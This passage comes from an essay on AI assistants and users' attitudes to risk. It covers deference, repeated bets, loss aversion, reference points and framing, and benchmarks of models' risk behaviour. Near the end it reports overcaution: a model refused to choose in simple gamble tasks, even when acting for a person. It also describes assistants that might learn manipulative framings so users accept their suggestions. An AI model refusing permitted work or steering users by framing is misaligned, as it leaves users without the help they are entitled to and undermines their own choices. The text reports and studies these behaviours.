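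Richard Pettigrew replies that we need to justify to people only the attitude to risk we use, and can then apply that attitude to the group's total welfare. Mogensen answers that the plans have equal totals on every ticket, so they tie under any attitude to risk. Someone who picked Plan 1 on this basis would ignore what both people wanted.

This is a problem for choices that affect future generations. Buchak uses her Risk Principle to argue for very cautious climate policies, since we don't know future people's attitudes. Pettigrew argues that similar caution could lead people who want to maximise total welfare to favour human extinction, because the future might go terribly wrong if humanity survives. He takes this as a warning against setting priorities in this way. According to Mogensen, respecting people's attitudes means assessing a gamble from each person's point of view. We can't do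 that for someone who will exist only in some outcomes, because they have no level of welfare in the others. The case for deference is therefore much stronger for an assistant's existing user than for people who may never be born.

### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for AI agents. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool produces results the user wants, and its developers set its attitude to risk or tightly limit the range of possible attitudes.

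The proxy model fits best when other people will treat the agent's actions as the user's own. If an assistant sends emails and arranges meetings in a cautious person's name, a bold message misrepresents that person even if it gets a good result. Lawyers and personal assistants have a similar duty to represent their clients faithfully, but travel agents don't, because their customers mostly want a good trip at a good price.

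Tools can still give users some control. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest a menu of travel assistants with different levels of caution, each with a published record of how many flights its users missed and how long they waited at airports. They base this on the menus of investment portfolios that companies offer ordinary savers. In one such comparison, a conservative portfolio would have turned $10,000 into $389,519 between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14.0%, while an aggressive one would have turned it into $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Neither will match a saver's attitude exactly, but the saver can see roughly how much return they would give up for a smaller maximum loss.

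Many options fall between the two models. Developers could start every user with the same default and let it adjust partway towards the user's attitude, or make an assistant more careful as the stakes rise.

An assistant that decides whether to take the £150 toss doesn't fit either model well. It resembles a tool because nobody will read its bets as messages from the user. But it is also making a decision that would otherwise be the user's, with the user's money, and Thoma thinks deference is most plausible in such cases. I think the second point matters more, because a user who dislikes having anyone risk their savings has the same complaint whether or not outsiders know about the bet. If the user picked a bold assistant from a clearly labelled menu, though, they have already said how much risk they want it to take.

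### Where deference stops

Some attitudes to risk are too reckless for an assistant to copy. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of an AI financial assistant that puts all its client's money into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies for a tiny chance of making billions. They doubt that a developer could responsibly offer such an assistant, even to a client who wanted it. They don't give a general test of recklessness, because what counts as reckless depends on the stakes and the setting.

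Refusing to help is often a better response than overriding the user. A human adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to place the order. An assistant can likewise decline a reckless instruction and leave the user free to act alone. It has less reason to refuse an extremely cautious user. Someone who insists on reaching the airport five hours early mostly wastes their own time, so the assistant can point this out and still book the taxi.

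Developers also can't make a risk acceptable just by getting the user to click "approve". In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after alerting its human supervisor only 0.2 seconds before impact. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers of AI agents may be tempted to avoid legal liability by asking users for approval similarly late. Users can take responsibility for a risk only if they have enough information to judge it and enough time to say no.

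Even a well-informed user can accept risks only on their own behalf. Someone terrified of being late might want their car to drive 30 mph over the speed limit to have the best chance of arriving on time. For them this is the cautious choice, but it endangers everyone else on the road, and none of those people agreed to it. The car should keep to a safe speed and suggest leaving earlier.

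## Does caution still make sense when an assistant makes many decisions?

The user's assistant keeps getting offers on the same terms as the £150 toss, so in practice it is choosing whether to take dozens of them over a year. A user who would refuse any one of these tosses might accept the whole lot. The assistant then has to determine whether to follow the user's preference about single tosses or about the whole set.

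### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. One bet loses money half the time. Ten bets lose money overall if he wins three or fewer of them, which has a probability of about 17%. A hundred bets lose money only if he wins 33 or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04%, and they bring in $5,000 on average.

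Samuelson thought the colleague was being inconsistent. Suppose he has played 99 tosses and can skip the last. If he would refuse a single toss whatever he had won or lost so far, he would prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning, he would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The proof assumes that the colleague maximises expected utility and that the tosses are independent. It also assumes that he would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he could reach during the series, from $10,000 poorer to $20,000 richer. The proof depends most on this last assumption. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series might be worth taking if single tosses became acceptable at higher levels of wealth.

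He also rejected the colleague's own reason, which was being virtually sure to come out ahead. Someone who always took the option more likely to leave them better off would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million.

A user whose exponential utility curve has a risk tolerance of £200 meets Samuelson's assumptions, because they are equally cautious at every level of wealth. For this user, one £150 toss is as bad as losing £11.76, and a hundred are as bad as losing £1,176. Yet the hundred bring in £2,500 on average and lose money overall less than 2% of the time, so refusing them seems much harder to defend than refusing one. Samuelson's proof shows that the colleague can't keep both answers under these assumptions, but not which one he should give up. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) reports that some behavioural economists think it wrong-headed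 to refuse a long series of good bets out of faith in expected utility.

Samuelson suggested that the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets, each a hundredth of the size. Splitting one bet into many small ones doesn't increase the largest possible loss, as adding more bets of the same size would. A hundred tosses that each win £1.50 or lose £1 bring in £25 on average, the same as one toss that wins £150 or loses £100. The user with the exponential curve would value the hundred small tosses at £24.61.

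### From small refusals to absurd ones

The exponential curve also implies refusing some larger bets no matter how big the prize, and Rabin's theorem shows that other curves have the same problem. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 at any level of wealth. If they maximise the expected utility of their total wealth, and extra money is never worth more to them as they get richer, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning any amount, however large.

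The refusal means that the next $11 would add no more utility than the last $10 did, so the next dollars are worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as the last ones. Since the utility curve only flattens, a dollar at the top of this $21 range is worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom. Each further $21 of wealth reduces the value of an extra dollar by at least another eleventh. By the time the person is $1,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most about 1% of what it is worth now. Even an enormous prize then adds too little utility to make up for losing $100.

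As Schechter (2006) explains in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj reply that Rabin's result is a problem only if utility depends on total wealth, not if it depends on income. This avoids the mathematical problem, but a person whose utility depends on the income from each bet, whatever they already own, is already judging bets one at a time.

Giving up expected utility may not help either, since *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that similar arguments apply to many of its rivals. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) reports that others blame a shifting reference point. It also argues that the extreme conclusions disappear when people have only their own subjective probabilities, but that exception doesn't cover bets with known odds, such as a fair coin toss. If a user refuses small bets of this kind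 at every level of wealth, the reason is very unlikely to be that each extra pound is worth less to them than the last.

### Judging one bet at a time

Loss aversion can explain why someone would refuse one toss but accept a hundred, if they apply it to the total. The table is for a user with λ = 2 who values each pound equally and takes probabilities at face value. It compares what the £150 tosses are worth to this user when they score each toss separately and when they add up the results first.

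| Number of tosses | Average gain | Chance of an overall loss | Score, each toss judged alone | Score, total judged once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £25 | 50% | −£25 | −£25 |
| 2 | £50 | 25% | −£50 | £0 |
| 10 | £250 | 17% | −£250 | +£190 |
| 100 | £2,500 | 1.8% | −£2,500 | +£2,490 |

The weight on losses is the same in the last two columns, but it affects the total less because wins cancel most of the losses before the user counts them. Samuelson's colleague also refused to take two of the $200 tosses. If loss aversion was his only reason, his λ was above 3, higher than the weight used here.

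Buchak's theory gives a similar result. With the risk function r(p) = p², one £150 toss scores −£37.50, but a hundred score about +£1,800.

Narrow bracketing means judging each risky choice alone instead of in combination with the others. Tversky and Kahneman devised a test for it in 1981, and Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated the test with real money in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*. People choose between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of £10, and, on the same sheet, between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. Prospect theory predicts that many will take the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is 10 pence better in either case.

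Of the 53 people who played for real money, 28% chose the worse pair. Rabin and Weizsäcker showed another 45 people the four possible combinations with the results already added up, and none chose the worse one. In a large American survey with hypothetical prizes of hundreds of dollars, adding up the results reduced the share who chose the worse pair from 66% to 6%. It was less effective in another example, where 29% still chose the worse combination, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they can't explain why.

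This is much clearer evidence of a mistake than a λ above 1, because no attitude to risk can justify taking the same gamble minus 10 pence. Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that a narrow bracketer can make this kind of mistake whenever adding a fixed sum to all of a gamble's prizes changes how cautious they are about it. A user with the exponential curve avoids the mistake, but only because adding a fixed sum doesn't change their caution, which is also why they would refuse all hundred tosses.

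Most people seem to bracket narrowly, at least in experiments. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that about 89% do, using a model that assumes everyone has the same attitude to risk. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, tested people individually in three experiments, on investments, sharing money and shopping. Narrow bracketing described 74% of them best, but only 40–43% fitted it closely, and no more than 16% fitted broad bracketing. Many people's choices therefore didn't fit either pattern well.

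### How often people look

People can also judge an investment too narrowly by checking it too often. If a fund's yearly return follows a bell curve with a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of 16%, and months are independent, an investor who checks monthly sees a loss 45% of the time, compared with 33% for one who checks yearly and about 8% for one who checks every ten years. If losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2), the fund scores about +3.5% over a year but −1% over a month, so the investor who checks monthly would rather hold cash.

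Economists call this combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation "myopic loss aversion". In 1995, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler used it to explain why American shares had paid so much more than bonds. They calculated that loss-averse investors who evaluated their returns about once a year would demand roughly that much extra to hold shares.

Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested the idea in the laboratory in 1997. In each of nine rounds, students could stake part of a sum of money on a lottery with a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. Some students chose a stake and saw the result every round. Others chose for three rounds at a time and saw the three results together. The first group staked about half their money and the second about two-thirds. Three rounds with equal stakes lose money overall only 30% of the time, compared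 with 67% for a single round.

Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters (2003), in *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment*, found the same pattern when people traded with each other. Prices of risky assets were higher when traders got less frequent feedback and had fewer chances to change their holdings. Because both differed at once, the result doesn't show the effect of less frequent feedback alone.

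The effect may also be weaker outside the laboratory. John Beshears and colleagues (2017) used longer delays between rounds and paid participants more than $200,000 in total, but failed to reproduce the effect with more realistic investments. They concluded that the earlier results depended on the extreme lottery, in which people either lose their whole stake or win a large multiple of it. An assistant therefore can't assume that sending fewer reports will make a user bolder.

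### One user's bets over a year

If a user will face many similar bets, the assistant may not need to decide whether loss aversion is a value or a mistake. It can leave λ at 2, apply it to the year's total and still find that the hundred tosses are well worth taking. This alters the user's attitudes less than the prospect-theory correction does, because the assistant keeps their dislike of losses and only adds up the results before applying it.

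The assistant is still assuming that the user cares about the yearly total, so it should ask. It could explain that a hundred tosses would earn £2,500 on average, with about a 2% chance of finishing the year behind and a 1% chance of finishing at least £500 behind. People may need these figures to judge the series properly. Klos and colleagues, in *Investment Decisions and Time Horizon*, asked people about gambles played once, 5 times or 50 times, and found that they overestimated the chance of an overall loss. If the user still refuses after seeing the correct figures, that is much better evidence of what they want than a string of separate refusals.

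Some users will have a good reason to refuse the bets. About 50 of the 100 tosses will lose, and a user who hears about each loss may be upset every time. If every £100 loss causes as much distress as losing another £100 would, the total distress is equivalent to losing £5,000 on average, twice the expected profit from the tosses. Adding up the money doesn't remove that distress. The user could choose to see only a yearly total, but if they would still worry about the bets, the assistant should not take them.

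### Many users with one bet each

A developer whose assistant serves a million people can also add up results across users. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether an AI system should choose as a stand-in for the individual who would otherwise have faced the decision, or for the designers and regulators who settle many such decisions at once. She calls this the moral proxy problem.

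In Thoma's first example, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 lives on average, but Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the first. A designer, however, might have to set one policy for a hundred independent cases. Always choosing the first accident would save exactly 100 people, while always choosing the second would save 150 on average, with about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. That chance is the same as in Samuelson's series, because the riskier rescue also gains two units or loses one compared with the safe option. Thoma thinks the designer would be unreasonably cautious to choose the certain rescue every time.

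Her second example is a self-driving car approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside. Staying in the lane has a 0.3% chance of killing this person. Changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. But over 100,000 independent cases, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more people overall is about 1 in 10,000.

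Thoma argues that either answer to the moral proxy problem has a drawback. If the systems copy individuals' caution, designers must knowingly accept a policy that will almost certainly lead to more deaths, and regulators must let them. If the systems follow the designers' view, companies or governments take control of choices that reasonable people make differently. An owner then has to accept that their car took a risk they would have refused, perhaps after seeing it end badly.

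Sharing responsibility between designers and owners doesn't solve the problem, because the system can follow only one policy. It would be unfair to blame designers for the extra deaths caused by owners' cautious settings, or owners for a gamble that made sense only across the whole fleet. Thoma points out that AI systems are usually built to maximise the average value of a goal, which in effect favours the designers' view without any argument for it.

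A cautious user who faces the choice once also gains nothing from the pool. When drivers agree on a common driving style to prevent traffic jams, each of them gets a shorter journey. But the cases in Thoma's examples are independent, so a common policy does not change any user's odds and only takes away the safer option.

Someone who knows only that they will be one of the four people in the rescue example has a good reason to prefer the riskier policy, even if there is only ever one rescue. Their chance of survival is 25% if the team always goes to the first accident and 37.5% if it always goes to the second. This supports the designers' view when a system imposes risks on people who could be in any of the positions, but it doesn't apply to the owner of a savings account, who bears the whole result of their own bet.

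Suppose a developer has a million users and its assistant gives each of them a single bet with an even chance of winning £15,000 or losing £10,000. The average gain will be very close to £2,500, and about 500,000 people will lose £10,000. The average gain doesn't help someone who has lost their savings, and an assistant meant to represent that person should not count other users' winnings as compensation. Having many users would help each one only if they shared their gains and losses. Samuelson made this point about insurance companies, which reduce each owner's risk by dividing it among more owners, not simply by insuring more ships.

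### When pooling fails

Even for a single user, a hundred bets are much safer than one only if they don't tend to lose together. If one coin settled all hundred tosses, the user would have an even chance of winning £15,000 or losing £10,000. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of results raises the chance of an overall loss from 1.8% to about 25%. Shares often fall together in a crash, so an assistant that treats a hundred share purchases as independent bets will badly underestimate the risk.

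The number of bets needed also depends on how favourable each one is. Thoma thinks the certain rescue is even easier to defend when the chance of saving three people is only 34%. The riskier rescue then saves 1.02 lives on average, and after a hundred cases it still has about a 46% chance of having saved fewer people in total than the certain rescue. It would take roughly 27,000 cases to bring that chance below 1%. An assistant shouldn't appeal to the long run when a user will buy one house or choose one pension, or when each bet is only slightly favourable.

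A user may also run out of money before they have taken enough bets to come out ahead. Suppose they have £300 for the £150 tosses and must stop when they can't cover another £100 loss. Over a hundred offers, the chance that they have to stop is about 40%. With £1,000, it is about 4%. An assistant can greatly reduce this risk by making smaller bets. If the user with £300 could win £15 or lose £10 on each toss, the chance of running out would be less than 1 in 10,000.

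Finally, Samuelson assumed that his colleague would have to finish the series, but most users can switch an assistant off whenever they like. A user who quits the first time they are behind has about a 75% chance of quitting during the hundred tosses, including a 50% chance of quitting after the first. This reduces their average gain from £2,500 to about £700. Before the first bet, the assistant should therefore ask how far behind the user could be without wanting to stop, and keep the bets small enough that an ordinary run of losses is unlikely to take them past that point.

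## Who sets the reference point when an AI presents the options?

Whether a user is ahead or behind depends on what their money is compared with, and an assistant that reports on it usually chooses the comparison. Suppose a user put £10,000 into a fund two years ago. The holding peaked at £11,400 last month and is worth £10,800 today. Prices have risen by 6% since the purchase, so it now takes £10,600 to buy what £10,000 bought then. Their goal is £12,000. The assistant can truthfully say that they have gained £800, that they have gained £200 after inflation, that they have lost £600 since last month, or that they are £1,200 short of their goal.

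The user can now move the money into cash and keep £10,800, or stay in the fund for another year, with an even chance of gaining £750 or losing £500. This is the £150 coin toss with both amounts multiplied by five. The table shows how both choices score for a user who values every pound equally, except that losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2).

| Compared with | Reference point | Cash (£10,800) | Fund (£11,550 or £10,300) | Better choice |
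|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | £10,000 | +£800 | +£925 | Fund |
| Purchase price plus inflation | £10,600 | +£200 | +£175 | Cash |
| Today's value | £10,800 | £0 | −£125 | Cash |
| Last month's peak | £11,400 | −£1,200 | −£1,025 | Fund |
| Savings goal | £12,000 | −£2,400 | −£2,150 | Fund |

Cash is better for any reference point between £10,550 and £11,050, and the fund is better for any other.

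If the extra weight on losses is a bias, the assistant can ignore it and stay in the fund, which gains £125 on average. If the extra weight is part of the user's welfare, the assistant can also raise that welfare by changing what the user compares the money with. Choosing correctly between the fund and cash improves the user's welfare score by at most £250, but comparing the same £10,800 with the purchase price instead of the goal improves it by £3,200. An assistant that maximised this score would put most of its effort into flattering comparisons, and the user would still be £1,200 short of the goal. So anyone who thinks loss aversion counts towards welfare also needs to explain which reference point is the user's own.

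### Where reference points come from

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, suggested that people usually compare results with a state they have got used to, but sometimes with a social norm, an expectation or an aspiration, which may be unrealistic. In their example, someone at a racecourse has lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet that could win it back. They could see the bet as a chance to gain $140 or lose $10 from where they are now, or as a chance to break even or finish the day $150 down. Prospect theory predicts that people will take more risk when they compare the result with where they started the day, and Tversky and Kahneman note that bets on outsiders are most popular in the last race.

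Rabin and another economist, Botond Kőszegi, proposed that people compare results with their recent expectations. In one version, meant for choices whose results arrive much later, someone who accepts a gamble comes to expect the gamble itself, and compares each possible result with every other. For the £150 toss, this gives a 25% chance of winning after expecting to lose (a gain of £250) and a 25% chance of losing after expecting to win (a loss of £250). Otherwise the result matches the expectation. Adding these feelings to the average gain, with λ = 2, gives

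25 + 0.25 × 250 − 0.25 × 2 × 250 = −£37.50

Buchak's formula gave the same score with the risk function r(p) = p². The two agree on every gamble if the user values each pound equally and takes probabilities at face value. A user with this kind of loss aversion therefore makes choices that Buchak's theory permits, and words like "win" and "lose" affect those choices only if they change what the user expects.

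But most people don't seem to use this reference point. In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) gave 139 students and employees of a Moldovan university 70 choices between gambles, with prizes of up to a week's salary. They estimated that 30% of people measured gains and losses from the status quo and another 30% from the largest amount they could guarantee themselves. Only 20% used the gamble itself as the reference point, and that share fell to 10% when the researchers left probability weighting out of their model of that rule. The study tested only rules based on the amounts and probabilities on offer, so it provides no evidence about whether people use savings goals or other people's results as reference points.

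Under the rule about guaranteed amounts, an assistant can move the reference point by changing which options it lists, even if it describes each one in the same words. With cash on the list, the user can guarantee £10,800. If the assistant lists only the fund and a riskier one that could fall to £9,500, the largest guaranteed amount drops to £10,300, and none of the original fund's possible outcomes count as losses any more.

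Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues also found in *Reference Point Formation* that the status quo was the most common reference point. The next most common was the amount the experimenter had told participants to expect, followed by what their peers expected to earn on average. An assistant that forecasts a 10% return, or mentions that similar savers made 12%, may therefore leave the user disappointed with an 8% gain.

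### Two classic experiments

Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper also contains the best-known evidence that wording can reverse attitudes to risk. They asked students to imagine that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. Of 152 students, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Only 22% of them preferred the programme in which 400 people would certainly die to the one with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die.

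Some critics argue that these answers don't conflict, because people may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. In one experiment, adding "exactly" reduced the effect. But the effect remained strong in a replication on the research blog Data Colada with about two and a half times as many people.

Incomplete descriptions explain part of the framing effect. "200 will be saved" leaves out the 400 who will die, while the description of the risky programme covers both possibilities. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, compared 81 combinations of wordings and found that such mismatches contribute to the effect. But a follow-up with 1,697 people, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, still found an effect among those who read complete descriptions of every option.

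The original result probably overstates the size of the effect. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that 36 research teams repeated the experiment before the pandemic and found an effect 53% to 67% as large as the original. In 2020, Gaines asked 1,000 Americans a version about COVID-19 and found a difference of only about five percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most other replications during the pandemic found clear effects, so the scenario's realism alone doesn't explain Gaines's result. Gaines's wording also made it easier to see that the options had the same average result.

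McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine choosing a treatment for lung cancer. Of every 100 people who had surgery, 90 survived the operation, 68 were alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiotherapy, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Tversky and Kahneman report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that 18% chose radiotherapy when they read how many people lived, and 44% when they read how many died. The wording affected experienced doctors no less than patients.

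This result is harder to interpret. Macchi and Zulato suspected in *Numbers do not add up!* that the death figures misled people because the figures are running totals. Those for surgery are 10, 32 and 66, and a reader who added them up would get 108 deaths among 100 patients. If so, some people who changed their choice had misunderstood the facts, and a clearer table would help them more than a different reference point. The review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a 2011 study in which people who relied on the data were more likely to choose surgery when they read about survival.

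### Learning from choices the assistant has framed

An assistant that learns a user's attitude to risk from choices it has worded may partly be learning the effect of its own wording. Suppose it always compares the fund with the £10,000 purchase price. The user stays invested, because even the bad result leaves them £300 ahead. As long as every result is above £10,000, a user with λ = 2 makes the same choices as someone with λ = 1, so the assistant concludes that the user isn't loss-averse. It then accepts an offer of the £150 toss overnight. The next morning the user objects, because they count gains and losses from yesterday's balance.

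If the assistant had always compared the fund with its current value, it would have estimated λ = 2 and refused the toss. Either version would predict the user's choices well as long as it kept describing options the same way, so good predictions wouldn't reveal the problem. The assistant needs to record which comparison it used for each choice and occasionally use a different one. If the user's choices change with the comparison, the assistant has measured its own influence, but it still doesn't know which choice the user would stand by.

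Commercial interests could make this worse. Tversky and Kahneman report that the credit-card industry wanted shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a cash discount, because customers dislike a surcharge more than missing a discount. A developer that earns a fee on each trade has a similar reason to prefer comparisons that encourage trading. A system trained to get users to accept its suggestions could also learn to use comparisons that make them more likely to accept, without anyone intending it.

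The user's own wording can start the cycle too. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that AI models give different advice when a question mentions losses instead of gains. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes an experiment that shows how such a cycle can grow. People judged an evenly balanced set of faces to be sad 53% of the time. An AI model trained on their answers said "sad" 65% of the time, and people who received its advice ended up saying it 61% of the time.

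Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible changes in people's preferences from manipulation. *Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences, in a single step and in total, from how they would have developed under a baseline policy. That baseline is hard to choose for reference points. Comparing the fund with its purchase price is a common way to report an investment, but it is no more neutral than comparing it with inflation.

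### How much a chatbot's wording matters

There is little direct evidence about chatbots and financial risk. The closest experiment is in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026). A chatbot asked people either simple questions about their tastes or demanding ones that involved comparing and remembering details, then gave them a choice like the disease problem. After the simple conversation, the wording had a weak effect, equivalent to a split of about 55% to 45%, which could be due to chance. After the demanding conversation, the effect was equivalent to a split of 68% to 32%.

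This suggests that a long, tiring conversation is a bad time to ask someone about risk. But the choice was hypothetical and the researchers wrote both versions, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence a chatbot has when it chooses its own words. In a separate investment task, describing one option as the person's current holding had no detectable effect.

Chatbots can influence people without giving false information. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with chatbots that gave the same facts but appealed to different values. The conversations shifted people's preferred budgets, though some people moved the other way when a chatbot's values clashed with theirs. The question was political and didn't involve a gamble. For personal finance, *AI Financial Advice*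 (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI recommendations change what people do.

The European Union's AI Act covers only the more harmful cases. It bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that used alarming comparisons to push people into ruinous trades might break this rule. A true statement about last month's peak almost certainly wouldn't, even though it costs a user £125 on average.

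### What the remedies cost

Showing the user several comparisons at once may help them decide accurately, but the combination can also affect their choice. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports a study of medical decisions in which people decided most accurately when they saw survival rates, death rates and the relative reduction in deaths together. In Gaines's survey, however, people who read about both lives saved and deaths chose the certain option more often than those who read about either alone. Five comparisons also make a long message, and Pilli and Nallur's results suggest that mental effort can strengthen the influence of wording.

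The assistant could instead give only final amounts, such as £10,800 for certain or an even chance of £11,550 or £10,300. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people would choose consistently if they converted every description into one standard form, and that thinking about total wealth may make an occasional loss less painful. But the user may still remember the purchase price, or take the guaranteed £10,800 as the reference point. Final amounts also leave out information that matters if the user needs the full £12,000 for a deposit on a flat.

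Users could also name their own reference point. The assistant might ask, "Below what amount would you feel you had lost money?" This gives the user the most control, but a question that mentions the peak could suggest the answer. The user may also pick an unrealistic goal and take large risks to reach it, like the person at the racecourse. It seems better to ask before any offer comes up, and to agree when to review the answer. For difficult decisions, Tversky and Kahneman think it can be more useful to ask people what they will feel when they get the result than what they want now. It is unclear whether reference points that users choose this way stay stable.

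The most cautious remedy is to act only on choices that stay the same under every comparison, in line with Bernheim and Rangel's rule. With a possible loss of £500, the user in the table would stay in the fund under all five comparisons only if the possible gain were above £1,000, and would choose cash under all five only if it were below £500. The rule gives no answer for gains between those amounts, including the actual gain of £750. If the user is unavailable, the assistant could fall back on the reference point they named earlier and tell them afterwards which comparison it used.

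## What attitudes to risk do AI systems apply now, and can they be fitted to a user?

If a user hasn't said how much risk an assistant may take, the assistant's language model still has to decide how much to take. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured how models from several developers do this. In their basic test, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The tokens have no use outside the game. The sure amount ranges from 5 to 15, and the researchers offered each amount 50 times. A model's certainty equivalent is the amount at which it would take the sure tokens half the time.

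The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. A model that gambles when the alternative is a sure 9 tokens, but takes a sure 10, scores about 9.5, because the method puts the switch halfway between the two amounts. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore count a model with that score as risk-neutral about tokens.

### The move towards risk neutrality

OpenAI's full-size models have become steadily less cautious on this test. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The trend was less regular among the smaller versions, but all the GPT-5.6 models were within half a token of neutrality. People are usually more cautious than that. A typical student in Tversky and Kahneman's study who valued every token equally would have a certainty equivalent of about 8.4.

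Better arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the change. When older models chose the option with the lower average, most had calculated the averages correctly but gave more weight to something else in the scenario. Newer models more often decide by the averages alone. When models chose the option with the higher average, the share of answers that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These figures come from the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

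*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that models maximise the average gain by default when they reason before answering. Its detailed estimates come from one small model, Qwen3-4B, which valued each dollar about equally, took probabilities nearly at face value and showed little loss aversion. A model like that would take the £150 coin toss. But Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a known 50% chance of a prize to an unknown chance of the same prize.

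Models seem to differ more when nobody states the odds. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three simulated tasks: flying a drone in shifting wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and dividing money among investments. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers compared how boldly participants acted when they rated the danger the same, so as not to mistake misjudgment of the danger for boldness.

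Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. This is only modest evidence that a model's attitude carries over from one kind of decision to another, because the order holds only if Grok 4 is left out, and five models are few. The models also covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the people did, so a very cautious or very bold user might not find a good match among them.

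### More cautious models

Claude Opus 5 is the main exception to the trend that Mikaelson and colleagues describe. It was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, while most other models stayed close to neutral in nearly all of them. It was most cautious in scenarios about its own autonomy and influence, which are weak evidence of how it would handle a user's savings.

A scenario about a teachers' pension fund is more relevant. The models had to choose between a fund with a guaranteed yearly return and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year for a decade. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were cautious here too, despite being near neutral elsewhere. Opus 5 gave conflicting answers even when the guaranteed return was 5% each time. In one answer it chose the safe fund because the teachers would suffer from a shortfall, and in another it chose the risky fund because 5%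 would probably leave a shortfall too. Both arguments are sensible, but a client would want to know which one the assistant would follow.

Opus 5 was also more sensitive to how the researchers asked. Its certainty equivalent differed by 1.459 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. This made no difference for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Opus 5's larger standard deviations and differences mean that it was less stable than the others, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as more stable.

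A model's behaviour can be stable because it judges risk well, but also because it overlooks things that should matter. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a Gemini model hardly changed its behaviour when the overall risk rose or its own resources were limited. A user with £300 left before payday needs an assistant that takes their limited money into account.

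A test with small sums can also mislead. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a gamble with equal chances of paying 50% less or 50% more than an average prize, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral at the lowest stakes, but at the highest it would accept a certain sum about 8% below the average. That discount grew from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Someone who tested an assistant with £100 and then gave it their pension could find that its attitude to risk had changed.

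A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. It refused every time when the tokens were for itself and 69% of the time when they were for a person. In one scenario it refused 89% of the time when the researchers described the gamble first, but only 1% when they described the sure option first. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the wording triggered a safety filter. For a user whose offer is about to expire, the model's refusal has the same effect as turning the offer down.

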